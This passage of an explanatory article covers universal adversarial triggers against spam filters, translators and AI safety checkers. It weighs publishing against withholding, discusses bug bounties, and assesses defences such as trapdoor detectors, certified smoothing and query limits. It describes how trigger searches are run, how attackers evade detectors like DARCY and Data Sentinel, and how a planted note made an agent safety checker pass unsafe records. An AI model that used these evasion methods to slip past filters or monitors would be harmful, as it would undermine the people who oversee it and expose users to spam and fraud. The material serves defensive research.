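The arithmetic applies to any search that an attacker can repeat, even though GPT-2 is long obsolete and wasn't filtering anything. As an invented example, suppose one search in 20 produces an excellent trigger. Then 50 searches have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance of producing at least one. At $2.50 each, they would cost $125. Anyone who receives the best trigger benefits from all 50 searches, including the 49 whose results weren't shared.

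### What the recipient still needs

The argument is right that copying a trigger is free, but only partly right that recipients need no skill or access, because a trigger can fail on a system slightly different from the one it came from. Most of the Jev suffixes did poorly on other tasks, though one did very well. Recipients can't tell which kind they have without testing it, which requires an account and some time.

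The instructions that made Google Translate answer questions are one example of a published trigger. They took no skill to use and spread within days, but they failed for many of the people who tried them.

Besides a trigger, a spammer needs things such as a sending domain with a decent reputation, a list of addresses and a scam that works on people. Most of those who already have these are established spammers, who are also the best placed to find their own tricks. Publication helps spammers most if many people lack only the trigger, but it's unclear how many do.

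There is better evidence, from the tests on Jev and Systran, that one trigger works in many messages. But each reuse gives defenders another chance to notice it.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that one sender finds a trigger and keeps it secret for 30 days. Alternatively, somebody publishes it and 1,000 senders use it for 2 days before the filter's operator blocks it. The number of extra spam messages delivered is

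D = N × m × d × s

where N is the number of senders, m is the number of messages each sends per day, d is the number of days, and s is the share of messages that arrive only because of the trigger. Let the secret sender send 100,000 messages a day, with s at 40%. All of these numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

| Assumptions about the 1,000 senders | One sender, 30 days | 1,000 senders |
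|---|---|---|
| Each sends 100,000 a day for 2 days | 1.2 million | 80 million |
| Each sends 100,000 a day, but the trigger works on only 5% of messages because many face other filters | 1.2 million | 10 million |
| Each sends 100,000 a day, and the block comes after 2 hours | 1.2 million | 3.3 million |
| Each sends 1,000 a day for 2 days | 1.2 million | 0.8 million |
| Each sends 1,000 a day, and the block comes after 2 hours | 1.2 million | 0.03 million |
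| Each sends 1,000 a day, and new variants keep the attack going for 30 days | 1.2 million | 12 million |

If every sender sends the same number of messages, publication is 67 times as bad, because 1,000 senders active for 2 days make 2,000 sender-days, compared with 30 without publication. The result reverses if the average newcomer sends fewer than 1,500 messages a day. That is plausible for Gmail, which makes new senders increase their volume slowly. A single established operation, such as the loan-offer campaign, can send over a million messages a day.

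How quickly the trigger is blocked matters just as much. Two days may be too long an estimate for a mail filter, since Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and too short for a small shop that screens reviews with a rented model and has nobody watching for new attacks.

The model measures the number of messages rather than the damage they do. Someone with a secret trigger has a reason to use it sparingly, on a few valuable frauds. Ten successful frauds at $20,000 each do the same financial damage as 80 million advertisements that cost their recipients a quarter of a cent each. The share s also has to exclude messages that would have arrived anyway through another trick, such as hidden text. If spammers already have tricks that work about as well, publishing another one changes little.

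A researcher who finds a trigger also can't know whether a criminal has already found it. Suppose one has. If the researcher publishes on day 10 and the operator responds by blocking the trigger on day 12, the criminal delivers 480,000 messages instead of 1.2 million. If 1,000 newcomers sending 1,000 messages a day add 800,000, the total is 1.28 million, about the same as if the researcher had said nothing. Telling the operator privately would have stopped the criminal without helping the newcomers, provided the operator acted on the warning.

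### A public string is also a signature

Once a string is public, defenders can search for it. If it is gibberish, it rarely appears in legitimate mail, so a filter can block it with little risk of losing messages people want. Defenders also use known attack texts to find out who is attacking. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of the public web for known patterns of prompt injection hidden in pages.

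A signature for one exact string stops people who can only copy the trigger, but does much less against people who can make variants, which are easy to find for some models. Arockiaraj and colleagues found damaging triggers even by drawing words at random. On negative film reviews, these triggers still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 20%, compared with 9% for triggers found by gradient search. Fluent triggers also make poor signatures, because honest people may write something similar.

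Variants of Jev's suffixes seem harder to make by hand, because the suffixes depend on particular words in a particular order. Someone who edits a published suffix to get around a block will probably stop the suffix from working. Five of the nine suffixes also share a sentence frame, so a defender could cover all five with one looser rule. But anyone with the search program can spend another $2.50 and may find a suffix with a different frame. Nobody has measured how many working suffixes Jev has, and that number would largely determine how useful a signature is.

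### The case for publishing

The researchers who attacked Google, Bing and Systran accepted that their paper might help attackers and embarrass the companies in the short term, but they expected it to lead to better translators in the long term. They compared it to studies showing that commercial translators were biased against women, which brought bad publicity and then improvements. The comparison is reasonable, except that their paper, unlike a study of bias, gives attackers a method they can use.

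Publishing the exact text also lets other people check the result, since a success rate is hard to evaluate without seeing what produced it. Liu and colleagues want readers to be able to do this without paying for new queries, and want defenders to be able to test their fixes on the same suffixes.

Liu and colleagues add that the suffixes don't extract data or produce harmful text, and that they affect only systems where an attacker can already write content. Every spam filter is such a system, so this limit is not very reassuring. They also tested Jev as a safety check on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A single note planted in material the agents had read made Jev pass 9 of 30 unsafe records as safe. They call this a critical risk.

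### The case for withholding

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, does not publish its attack prompts. The benchmark, from an industry consortium, measures how well language models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. On eight models, the attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The paper gives these results and a general description of the methods, but only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings.

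One reason was to avoid helping attackers. Another was that developers could train their models to pass a public test without making them any safer in general.

The attacks in the benchmark came from published papers, practitioners and community submissions, so a determined attacker could collect many of them. The attacker wouldn't know which ones work best, though, and Heidenreich and Williams's results suggest that knowing this would help a lot. Anybody can download the eight models, so a developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people already have. This makes the case for secrecy stronger than it would be for a translation website.

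Maple and colleagues propose judging each release by how severe the harm is, how well the attack transfers, how easily it scales and whether anyone can patch the weakness. By these criteria, the 2020 translation phrases were fairly safe to publish because the harm was modest and each company could change its own service centrally. The case for publishing the Jev suffixes is less clear. They scale well and at least one transfers widely, but TypeSafe could fix the model for most of its customers at once, if it knows how.

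Withholding only the suffixes would have done little in that case beyond keeping the attack from people who can't program, because the paper describes the search in enough detail for a competent programmer to rebuild it. Delaying the release of both the code and the suffixes would have protected TypeSafe's customers better, but outsiders would have had to wait to check the results.

### How the vendors found out

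Both groups of researchers told the companies about their attacks. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues sent the three translation companies a defence, but it would only have made a translator harder to copy. It wouldn't have stopped the phrases already found from working. Wallace and colleagues also deleted their copied models and the data from those experiments, and deliberately made their examples silly. But they printed the exact phrases and noted that the attacks still worked in April 2020. They don't say how long the companies had to respond.

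Liu and colleagues gave TypeSafe more information. They used its official channel for security reports and sent everything it needed to replay each case. TypeSafe can't have had long to respond before publication, because the study appeared the month after Jev's launch.

Even a careful plan can fail. Willison (2026) describes a leak in October, as the developers of the programming language PHP prepared to announce fixes for two serious flaws. Attack programs were circulating by the night before the release. PHP's users could at least install the fixes the next day, but a weakness that a language model has learned may have no fix ready, in which case a short period of secrecy is of limited use.

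A public Tumblr post was the first report of the Google Translate problem in 2026. One user who repeated the tests considered reporting them to Google, but decided not to because Google's reward programme excludes prompt injection.

### What Google's bounty pays for

That user was broadly right about the rules, though the exclusion is narrower than it sounds. Under Google's original criteria (Google, 2023), prompt injections qualified if they invisibly changed a victim's account, or if they affected a tool whose answers are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Making a product say something false or forbidden in one's own session did not qualify. An injection that got phishing past an AI mail filter probably would have.

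In October 2025 Google moved these reports to a separate AI programme, with base rewards of up to $20,000. Bonuses can raise a reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. According to SecurityWeek, Google treats the excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks as content problems and wants people to report them through its products, with details of the model and context.

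An injection still qualifies if it leads to one of the harms on Google's list. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the examples of a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. The list also covers phishing, but only if attackers can plant lasting web code on a Google-branded site where other users will see it.

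A universal trigger that only gets spam delivered or spoils a translation doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Anyone who finds one may therefore get no money for reporting it, but can get attention by publishing it. These rules appear to still be in force. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents the separate programme as an improvement that clarified the scope and rewards.

Google has practical reasons to be selective. In its first year of paying for reports on generative AI, it received over 140, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That rate was similar to those of its other programmes, but AI has since made reports much easier to produce. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product reports in its separate bounty for open-source software after receiving a large number of automated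 submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

A bounty could avoid much of that flood by accepting only universal attacks and requiring each one to work on test messages that the finder hasn't seen. Google could run this test automatically for a spam filter. Some developers already give universal jailbreaks special attention, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic bounty as an example.

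## Experiments on defences inside the model

Blocking a known trigger does not fix the weakness it exploits, so researchers have tried to make the model itself more resistant to triggers, or to detect them as the model processes the text.

Many of these defences do well in static tests, which use a fixed set of known attacks. Adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, are a much harder test, and most of the defences tested against them did badly.

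### Cleaning the input

The simplest defence is to give the model the same text that the recipient sees. Before the model classifies a message, a program deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones. It also removes any parts of the message that a mail program wouldn't show. This rejoins the split words in the loan offers and removes the hidden stories from the gift-card emails.

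Once a character is on the program's list, hiding it inside words no longer works in any message, so the main risk is an incomplete list. Unicode has more than 150,000 characters and keeps growing. Reading the words from an image of the message requires no list but takes more computation.

Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, and replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks Latin would garble real Russian. This damage matters little if a spam filter cleans only its own copy and delivers the original. Machine translation needs more careful cleaning because the system translates the cleaned text. Many newsletters contain a hidden line that mail programs show as a preview, so ignoring hidden text is safer than blocking every message that contains it.

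An attacker who knows about the cleaning can use visible words instead, like those in the triggers from 2019. Cleaning is still worth doing because spammers have actually used hidden text and invisible characters.

### Filtering out gibberish

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds surprising. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

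perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

A short trigger barely changes the perplexity of a whole message. Suppose a 100-token email has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds three tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The email's perplexity rises only to about 26. A filter could instead check a few tokens at a time, and the trigger alone would have a perplexity of 100,000. But an unusual surname, a part number or a typing error might score as high, so the filter would raise more false alarms.

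An attacker can also penalise high perplexity when searching for a trigger. Arockiaraj and colleagues scored each candidate phrase by how badly it misled the classifier, then subtracted 0.00005 times its perplexity under GPT-2. A phrase with a perplexity of 100,000 lost 5 points, about as much as it could gain by fooling the classifier. The resulting phrases were almost as damaging as gibberish. The researchers didn't test these phrases on an actual filter, so it isn't known how many would have passed.

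### Retraining on triggers

A model can also learn to ignore triggers if its training data includes them with the correct labels. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly searched for triggers that made negative film reviews look positive, added the triggers to training reviews and retrained the model. They ran 100 rounds in about two hours.

According to the paper's summary, this raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. The detailed results show a larger gain, from 3.0% to 48.8%, and the 12% seems to come from a different experiment in the same paper. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. In this version, the best of three, every review used for retraining carried a trigger. When the researchers mixed in the original reviews, accuracy under attack reached only 32.9%, and accuracy without an attack fell to between 78% and 79%.

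Even in the best version, triggers flipped about 42% of the reviews that the model otherwise got right, down from 96% before. A 42% success rate would still be useful to a spammer. The result also comes from one small collection of film reviews, and accuracy varied a lot from round to round.

Searching for new triggers in every round matters because a model that has seen a single published trigger may learn to ignore only that string.

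### Planted trapdoors

DARCY is a defence designed specifically against universal triggers. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) borrowed the idea of a honeypot, a decoy that security staff set up to attract intruders. They deliberately gave the model a few weaknesses so that an attacker's search would find those first.

The defender first chooses some words as trapdoors for each label. To protect the label "positive", for example, the defender adds the chosen words to some negative reviews, labels these "positive" and trains the model on them along with the normal data. This technically plants a backdoor, because the words become an easy way to get a "positive" result. A gradient search therefore tends to settle on them or on words with a similar effect. A second, smaller model then checks the classifier's last layer and flags texts that produce the pattern typical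 of a trapdoor.

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on three kinds of neural classifier and four datasets of film reviews, news topics, and subjective and objective sentences. They summarise the results by saying that it detected up to 99% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 2% in most cases. With five trapdoors per label, DARCY detected between 95.4% and 100% of attacked texts. The false-alarm rate was below 2% in 7 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, but reached 11.0% in one. The classifiers' F1 scores on ordinary text stayed within 2 points of their earlier values.

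They also tested DARCY on fake news. A classifier trained on over 4,000 articles was 75% accurate, but adding a three-token trigger to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. This is more direct evidence that a universal trigger can fool a fake-news classifier than the comment attacks described earlier, though the classifier wasn't very accurate to begin with. Readers hardly noticed the trigger. When 78 people rated the articles for readability, 250-word articles averaged 7.4 out of 10 with or without it. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of these attacks.

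A much simpler defence did nearly as well on some datasets. Le and colleagues attacked their own model several times and trained a detector on the triggers they found. The detector caught 87.5% to 99.6% of attacks on three datasets, but only 37% to 68% on the fourth, where the model apparently had too many weaknesses for a few searches to cover.

### Attackers who know about the trapdoors

Le and colleagues tested their defence by attacking it themselves. An attacker who suspected trapdoors and trained a copy of the detector could reduce detection to nearly zero if there was only one trapdoor per label, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more. When the attacker had access to the real detector and could search for triggers that it missed, detection fell sharply however many trapdoors there were.

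In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) developed a stronger attack of this last kind, which looks for triggers that the detector can't distinguish from ordinary text. They first repeated the original attack against DARCY with five trapdoors, then tried their own. The table gives the range of results across the same four datasets.

| Classifier | Detected, original attack (Le and colleagues) | False alarms | Detected, original attack (Peng and colleagues) | False alarms | Detected, new attack (Peng and colleagues) |
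|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 96.0–100% | 0.8–6.8% | 94.0–100% | 7.9–41.3% | 28.6–53.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.3–100% | 1.1–11.0% | 99.5–100% | 7.2–13.7% | 1.7–9.2% |
| BERT | 95.4–100% | 0.1–6.2% | 85.0–91.7% | 1.6–27.5% | 32.4–100% |

The detector scored 100% for BERT under the new attack, but this is not a success because it also flagged every innocent text in that test. The false alarms in the repeat of the original attack are almost as worrying as the missed attacks. The false-alarm rate was 1% in the inventors' tests but up to 41% when somebody else ran the defence, so its reliability may depend heavily on how carefully the operator sets it up.

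Adding more trapdoors isn't a way out. With 50 in the convolutional network, its accuracy fell by almost 35 percentage points.

Peng and colleagues also attacked models trained to withstand small, worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each word. On news topics, the new triggers lowered a recurrent network's accuracy by 33 points without this training and by only 7 to 9 points with it. BERT's accuracy fell by 56 points without the training and by 34 to 68 points with it, depending on the method, so one version of the training made the attack more effective. This kind of training prepares a model for slight changes everywhere in a text, which may not help much against a few added words with a large effect.

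### What a 2% false-alarm rate means in practice

Even without an adaptive attacker, a detector can be much less useful than its percentages suggest, because most messages don't contain a trigger. For example, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of innocent messages might scan a million messages, of which 1,000 carry a trigger. It would flag 990 attacks and 19,980 innocent messages, so fewer than 1 in 20 of the flagged messages would be an attack.

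An operator who deleted every flagged message would lose 20 innocent ones for every attack stopped. Checking the flagged messages by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 175 hours. For half of the flagged messages to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. In Le and colleagues' main test, DARCY reached that rate with only one combination of classifier and dataset.

The same detector would be much more useful during a large attack. If a trigger became popular and 100,000 of the million messages carried it, the detector would flag 99,000 attacks and 18,000 innocent messages, so about 85% of its alarms would be right. But an attack that large would also be easier to notice in other ways. It may therefore be better to examine flagged messages more closely than to delete them.

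### Making a detector look unreliable

An attacker can also cause false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, added words to texts so that a detector reported an attack while the classifier it protected still gave the right answer. A moderator who reviews such a text sees a correct verdict and an alarm that seems pointless. After enough false alarms, the operator may stop trusting the detector or switch it off, which would make a real attack easier.

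Rusert tested an attack on three detectors, using film reviews and news topics. One detector replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if this changes the classifier's confidence by more than a set amount. On average, the attack cut the three detectors' accuracy by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. The attack was tailored to each input and needed the numeric scores of both the classifier and the detector. An outsider would seldom get the detector's scores.

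Three people then saw both models' verdicts and judged whether texts were under attack. Their majority view agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, but on only 41% of the RedHerring texts. These figures rest on 40 texts of each kind, and the three people often disagreed with each other. Calling the alarms on RedHerring texts false is also a little unfair, because somebody had altered those texts, but an alarm about a harmless alteration still wastes a moderator's time.

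Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts helped very little, raising its accuracy on new ones from 3–11% to 12–16%. Ordinary attacks tend to leave a classifier with low confidence in its answer, so Rusert suggested the simpler remedy of using that confidence to decide whether to trust an alarm. This worked better than retraining. For the detector that replaces rare words, it raised accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but reduced the share of real attacks caught from 96.8% to 88.9%.

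This remedy might work less well against universal triggers. The real attacks in Rusert's test changed words only until the classifier's decision changed, which often leaves it with low confidence in its wrong answer. A trigger search continues past that point and can make the classifier confidently wrong, so the check would dismiss a correct alarm.

### Why good results in static tests mislead

DARCY's fall from nearly 100% detection to less than 10% on one type of classifier is not unusual. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences for language models. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

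Two defences changed the prompt to make the user's task clearer, by marking the trusted text or repeating the task after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate detectors let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

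A defence called Data Sentinel gives a language model a secret word to repeat and checks whether untrusted text distracts it from doing so. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this check but still made a model assigned to classify sentiment detect spam instead, or the reverse. The model did the attacker's chosen task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

A static test fails to predict such results because the known attacks were made to beat older systems, and a defender can learn to recognise them without fixing the weakness they exploit. Nasr and colleagues think that training against attacks gives meaningful protection only if each round of training includes a search for new ones, and then only against the kinds of attack covered by the search. Arockiaraj and colleagues' loop was a small version of this kind of training.

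These results don't show that every spammer can beat every defence. Nasr and colleagues had plenty of computing power, and their search used the detector's confidence when attacking detectors. They tested whether a defence can be beaten, not how hard that is. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people between them broke every defence they tried, but a typical spammer doesn't have that many motivated people. None of the 12 defences was a conventional spam filter. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are still worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

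Their results show that a low success rate for old attacks is not a measure of safety. An operator choosing a defence should ask who tried to break it, how hard they tried, and whether they knew how it worked.

### Guarantees against a few changed words

Certified methods aim to prove that no attack up to a certain size can change the decision. An adaptive attacker who stays within that size then gains nothing from knowing the method. Until recently, most such proofs for text covered only word replacement and did not hold if an attacker added even one word, so they did not cover universal triggers, which are added to the text.

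*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that covers added, deleted and replaced words. The method makes many copies of a message and randomly deletes about 90% of the words from each. A classifier trained on such fragments labels every copy, and the majority label is the final result. If the majority is large enough, a formula gives the number of word changes that cannot overturn it.

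This works for added words because some of the thinned copies contain none of them. If the classifier labels every thinned copy of a spam message as spam, and an attacker then adds n words, each added word has a 90% chance of deletion, so a share of 0.9ⁿ of the copies contains none of the added words. The classifier still labels those copies as spam, because they are just like copies of the original message. Even if it mislabels all the others, "spam" remains the majority verdict as long as 0.9ⁿ is more than half. This share is 0.53 for six words and 0.48 for seven, so the guarantee covers at most six added words, however good the classifier is.

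The table shows how much less accurate a classifier with the guarantee was than the same kind of classifier without it. The median is the number of word changes the guarantee covered for a typical text.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 words |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 words |
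| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 words |
| AG News, topics | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 words |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 words |

For spam, the defence lost very little accuracy, and at least half of the emails got the maximum guarantee of six words. Any three-word trigger, including one nobody has found yet, would fail against those emails, and no other defence in this field offers a comparable guarantee.

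The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to classify each text and 4,000 more to calculate its guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence. A service that blocks 10 million spams a minute, as Google says Gmail does, would need to run the classifier 10 billion times a minute to classify those messages alone. A small organisation could use the method more easily, or an operator could reserve it for doubtful messages.

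The guarantee is also limited to the stability of a decision, so the method may certify a mistake if the filter already classifies a spam message as legitimate.

### Why a long addition escapes

A spammer can add more than six words. Lowd and Meek's simplest attacks added more than 100, and hidden stories can be longer. With 50 added words, only about 0.5% of the copies would contain none of them, so the proof would not cover the other 99.5%.

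Deleting more words extends the guarantee, but covering 50 added words would require deleting at least 98.6% of every message, which leaves about three words of an average SpamAssassin email. Three random words are rarely enough to recognise spam. The classifier may still withstand additions longer than the guarantee covers, since it may be more robust than the proof can show, but the operator has to rely on tests to find out.

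Spam filters also face attackers who write the entire message. A certificate guarantees that small changes to a particular text won't change the filter's decision, but a spammer can start again with a different text.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Longer texts can lose more words and still make sense. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text and gives a new proof for a varying rate. On average, its guarantees covered over 50% more word changes than those of earlier methods, and accuracy on ordinary text was at most 2% lower. The gains were especially clear for spam and unreliable news, where lengths vary a lot.

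The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of different texts that a guarantee covers. In the earlier spam results, a guarantee of six words covered about 10³⁹ texts, or six to seven orders of magnitude per word. At that rate, the improvement amounts to only about five more words.

By the arithmetic above, the guarantee of a method that keeps about 22 words of each message could cover about 30 added words in a 1,000-word email. The guarantee stays small for short emails, so a spammer can get around it by keeping the message short.

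*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) directly addresses added suffixes and finds the same limit for methods that mask words at random, whose guarantee shrinks exponentially as the suffix gets longer. Replacing words with random other words gives a stronger guarantee, because a randomized copy of the attacked text could then also have come from the clean text. This is promising for short triggers, but an attacker can still keep adding text.

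For large language models, the amount of computation is an even bigger obstacle, since each copy requires another computationally intensive run of the model. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce this computation, and calculates its guarantee on a filtered version of the input.

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, also relies on random changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in a static test, inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length into known attack suffixes cut their success rate to below 1%. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee, which holds only if a suffix rarely works after a certain number of its characters have changed. An attacker could look for a suffix that breaks this assumption by testing each candidate with random changes and keeping those that still work most often. The Jev suffixes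 would probably fail against such a defence, since changing one important word was enough to disable them, but Liu and colleagues had no reason to search for suffixes that survive random changes.

### Altering translations to mislead copies

Most of these certificates apply to a choice between fixed labels, so they don't carry over easily to a translator. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues instead looked for a way to make copies of a translation service less faithful, because their attacks on Google, Bing and Systran had depended on such copies.

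The defended translator produces 100 alternative translations of each sentence and discards any that differ too much from its first choice. It estimates how training on each remaining translation would change an attacker's copy of the translator, then returns the one that would push the copy furthest from the direction it should take. The user gets a slightly different translation, and an attacker who collects millions of them trains a worse copy.

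The researchers tested this on their own German-to-English model with input-specific attacks, in which nonsense produces a malicious translation. Without the defence, 38% of the attacks prepared on a copy of the model also worked on the original. The defence reduced this to between 32.5% and 27.0%, depending on how far translations could differ from the model's first choice. Some attacks will always transfer, because even two models trained on separate halves of the data shared 11.5% of attacks. If that is the lowest realistic rate, the most effective setting removed about 40% of the additional transfer caused by copying.

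The defence also made the translations worse. In one example, the service's BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 33.8, and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. A company might accept a loss of 0.8 points to hinder a competitor who wants to copy its product. But that is a large loss for a defence that stops fewer than a third of the attacks, especially since it also has to compute 100 translations per sentence.

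Wallace and colleagues didn't test this defence against universal triggers or against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might collect more translations or combine answers from several services. Translators built on general-purpose language models have also made the defence less relevant, because an attacker who can mislead one with a plain instruction doesn't need a copy of it.

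## Defences around the model and what operators report

A phrase that fools a text model isn't much use on its own. The attacker also has to get many messages or posts past the operator's other checks, use the phrase repeatedly before anyone blocks it, and gain something from the model's errors. Operators can make finding the phrase and each of these steps harder without improving the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

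### Making the search expensive

Hiding scores makes a trigger harder to find. The search that beat Jev kept changes that raised the probability of a wrong answer, and a service that returned only "yes" or "no" would hide most of those small increases.

Rounding the scores hides only part of the signal from an attacker, because a universal search averages over many documents. Suppose a service rounds probabilities to the nearest 0.1. If a change raises one document's probability from 0.11 to 0.14, the rounded score stays at 0.1. But if the same change raises another document's probability from 0.14 to 0.16, its rounded score jumps from 0.1 to 0.2, and the average over ten documents rises by 0.01. The attacker can still follow this signal, but needs more documents and therefore more queries.

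Removing scores also disadvantages customers, who use them to set thresholds and investigate mistakes. The loss is sometimes small. Proofpoint, for example, told customers that removing its score header would not make the filter less effective.

Query limits also slow the search for a trigger, but they don't affect anyone who already has one. If a provider allowed 1,000 queries a day per account, a search of 50,000 queries would take one account 50 days, or 50 accounts one day. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider checks new accounts. Providers could also watch for the search itself, since submitting the same few documents thousands of times with different endings doesn't look like ordinary use.

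In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 AI practitioners how many queries outsiders could send to their systems. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that some published attacks used.

| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Attacks of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Only attacks prepared elsewhere |
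| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | Rephrasing one post with TREPAT (50) |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | Rewriting one news article with BERT-ATTACK (about 910) |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | Lowd and Meek's simpler word search (3,100 to 4,300); the universal search on Jev (50,000) |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | Lowd and Meek's search for the fewest changes (median 119,000 to 261,000) |
| No limit | 15.6% | Copying a commercial translator (about 4.5 million sentences) |
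| No answer | 19.1% | |

So at least 17% of the practitioners worked on systems that would allow a search as large as the one on Jev. The survey covered all kinds of AI systems, so the share among spam filters or translators could be very different. Hiding the results was much rarer than refusing queries. 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, while 7.4% accepted queries but kept the outputs private.

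Neither measure stops work that attackers do on their own computers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, where it is difficult to prevent. A query limit can slow an attacker who is collecting answers to train an imitation model, but once the attacker has that copy, they can search it for attacks as often as they like.

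### Checks that don't depend on the wording

Sender authentication and reputation make a trigger harder to reuse, because each spammer who receives it still needs trusted domains to send from. The loan-offer campaign that Microsoft studied used hundreds of disposable domains, with names built from a small set of words such as "capital" and "boost".

But attackers can also exploit a legitimate service's reputation, as they did in the same campaign. About 92% of the campaign's mail in two measured weeks came from a single block of network addresses belonging to the marketing service ActiveCampaign. Blocking those addresses would have stopped most of the campaign, but it would also have blocked legitimate newsletters.

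Authentication doesn't show whether the sender is honest, because spammers can authenticate domains they own. It also depends on correct settings. In another post, Microsoft describes phishing emails with forged senders that got through because organisations routed their mail in complicated ways and had misconfigured their protection against forgery. Organisations whose mail went directly to Office 365 were not vulnerable.

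Link and attachment checks examine what a message leads to. A trigger doesn't change the phishing page behind a link, and a filter can open the link in an isolated environment to check it. The attacker then needs a new page each time a filter recognises the old one. But attackers also disguise this part of the message. The links in the loan offers went through ActiveCampaign's tracking domains, which have legitimate uses. Microsoft (2025) reported blocking a campaign that had probably used AI-written code to disguise its payload. These checks can't catch a fake invoice that contains only text.

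### When several models vote

Using several models helps most if a trigger doesn't transfer between them. Suppose a trigger fools one model 40% of the time and two others 5% of the time each, and their errors are independent. If the majority decides, the message gets through only about 4% of the time. But if the trigger fools each model 40% of the time, the message still gets through about 35% of the time, and the operator has tripled the computation to reduce the rate by only five percentage points.

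The operator could instead block a message if any of the three models flags it. In the second case, this would cut the attacker's success rate from 35% to 6.4%, but it would also block more innocent mail. If each model wrongly flags a different 0.1% of innocent mail, the filter would block 0.3% of it, which is a lot for a large provider.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. A second model helps more if it uses different information, such as images or the relationship between sender and recipient.

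### Blocking strings and patching models

Attackers gain little from a universal trigger unless they reuse it, so one new rule can stop every copy. For the loan offers, Microsoft recommends a rule that combines the invisible characters with the pattern of the domain names, and uses details of the sending infrastructure as supporting evidence. Combining signals would be even more useful against a fluent trigger, since legitimate senders might write the same phrase but are unlikely to send it from a week-old loan domain.

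Attackers can respond by changing whatever the rule looks for. Microsoft warns that as a campaign evolves, one signature may stop matching it while another still works. Operators therefore need to keep monitoring a campaign after blocking its current form.

To remove the underlying weakness, the operator has to retrain the model or replace part of it, then check that ordinary mail still gets through. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) lists patching among the gaps in machine learning security, along with the lack of a way to track and rate flaws as the software industry does.

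### Human review and limits on damage

Human reviewers can catch a trigger that every model misses, but only if they see the message. Many systems send reviewers the messages that the model classifies with low confidence. A good trigger makes the model confidently wrong, so reviewers may not see the message. Operators can partly solve this by also reviewing a random sample of messages that the model cleared.

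Checking a random sample of the messages that pass the filter is a good defence against mass use of a trigger, but a poor one against a few valuable frauds. Suppose operators check 1 in 1,000. If spammers get 100,000 messages through with a trigger, reviewers will see about 100 of them and should soon notice the repeated phrase. A fraudster who sends only ten emails has a 99% chance that none will be checked.

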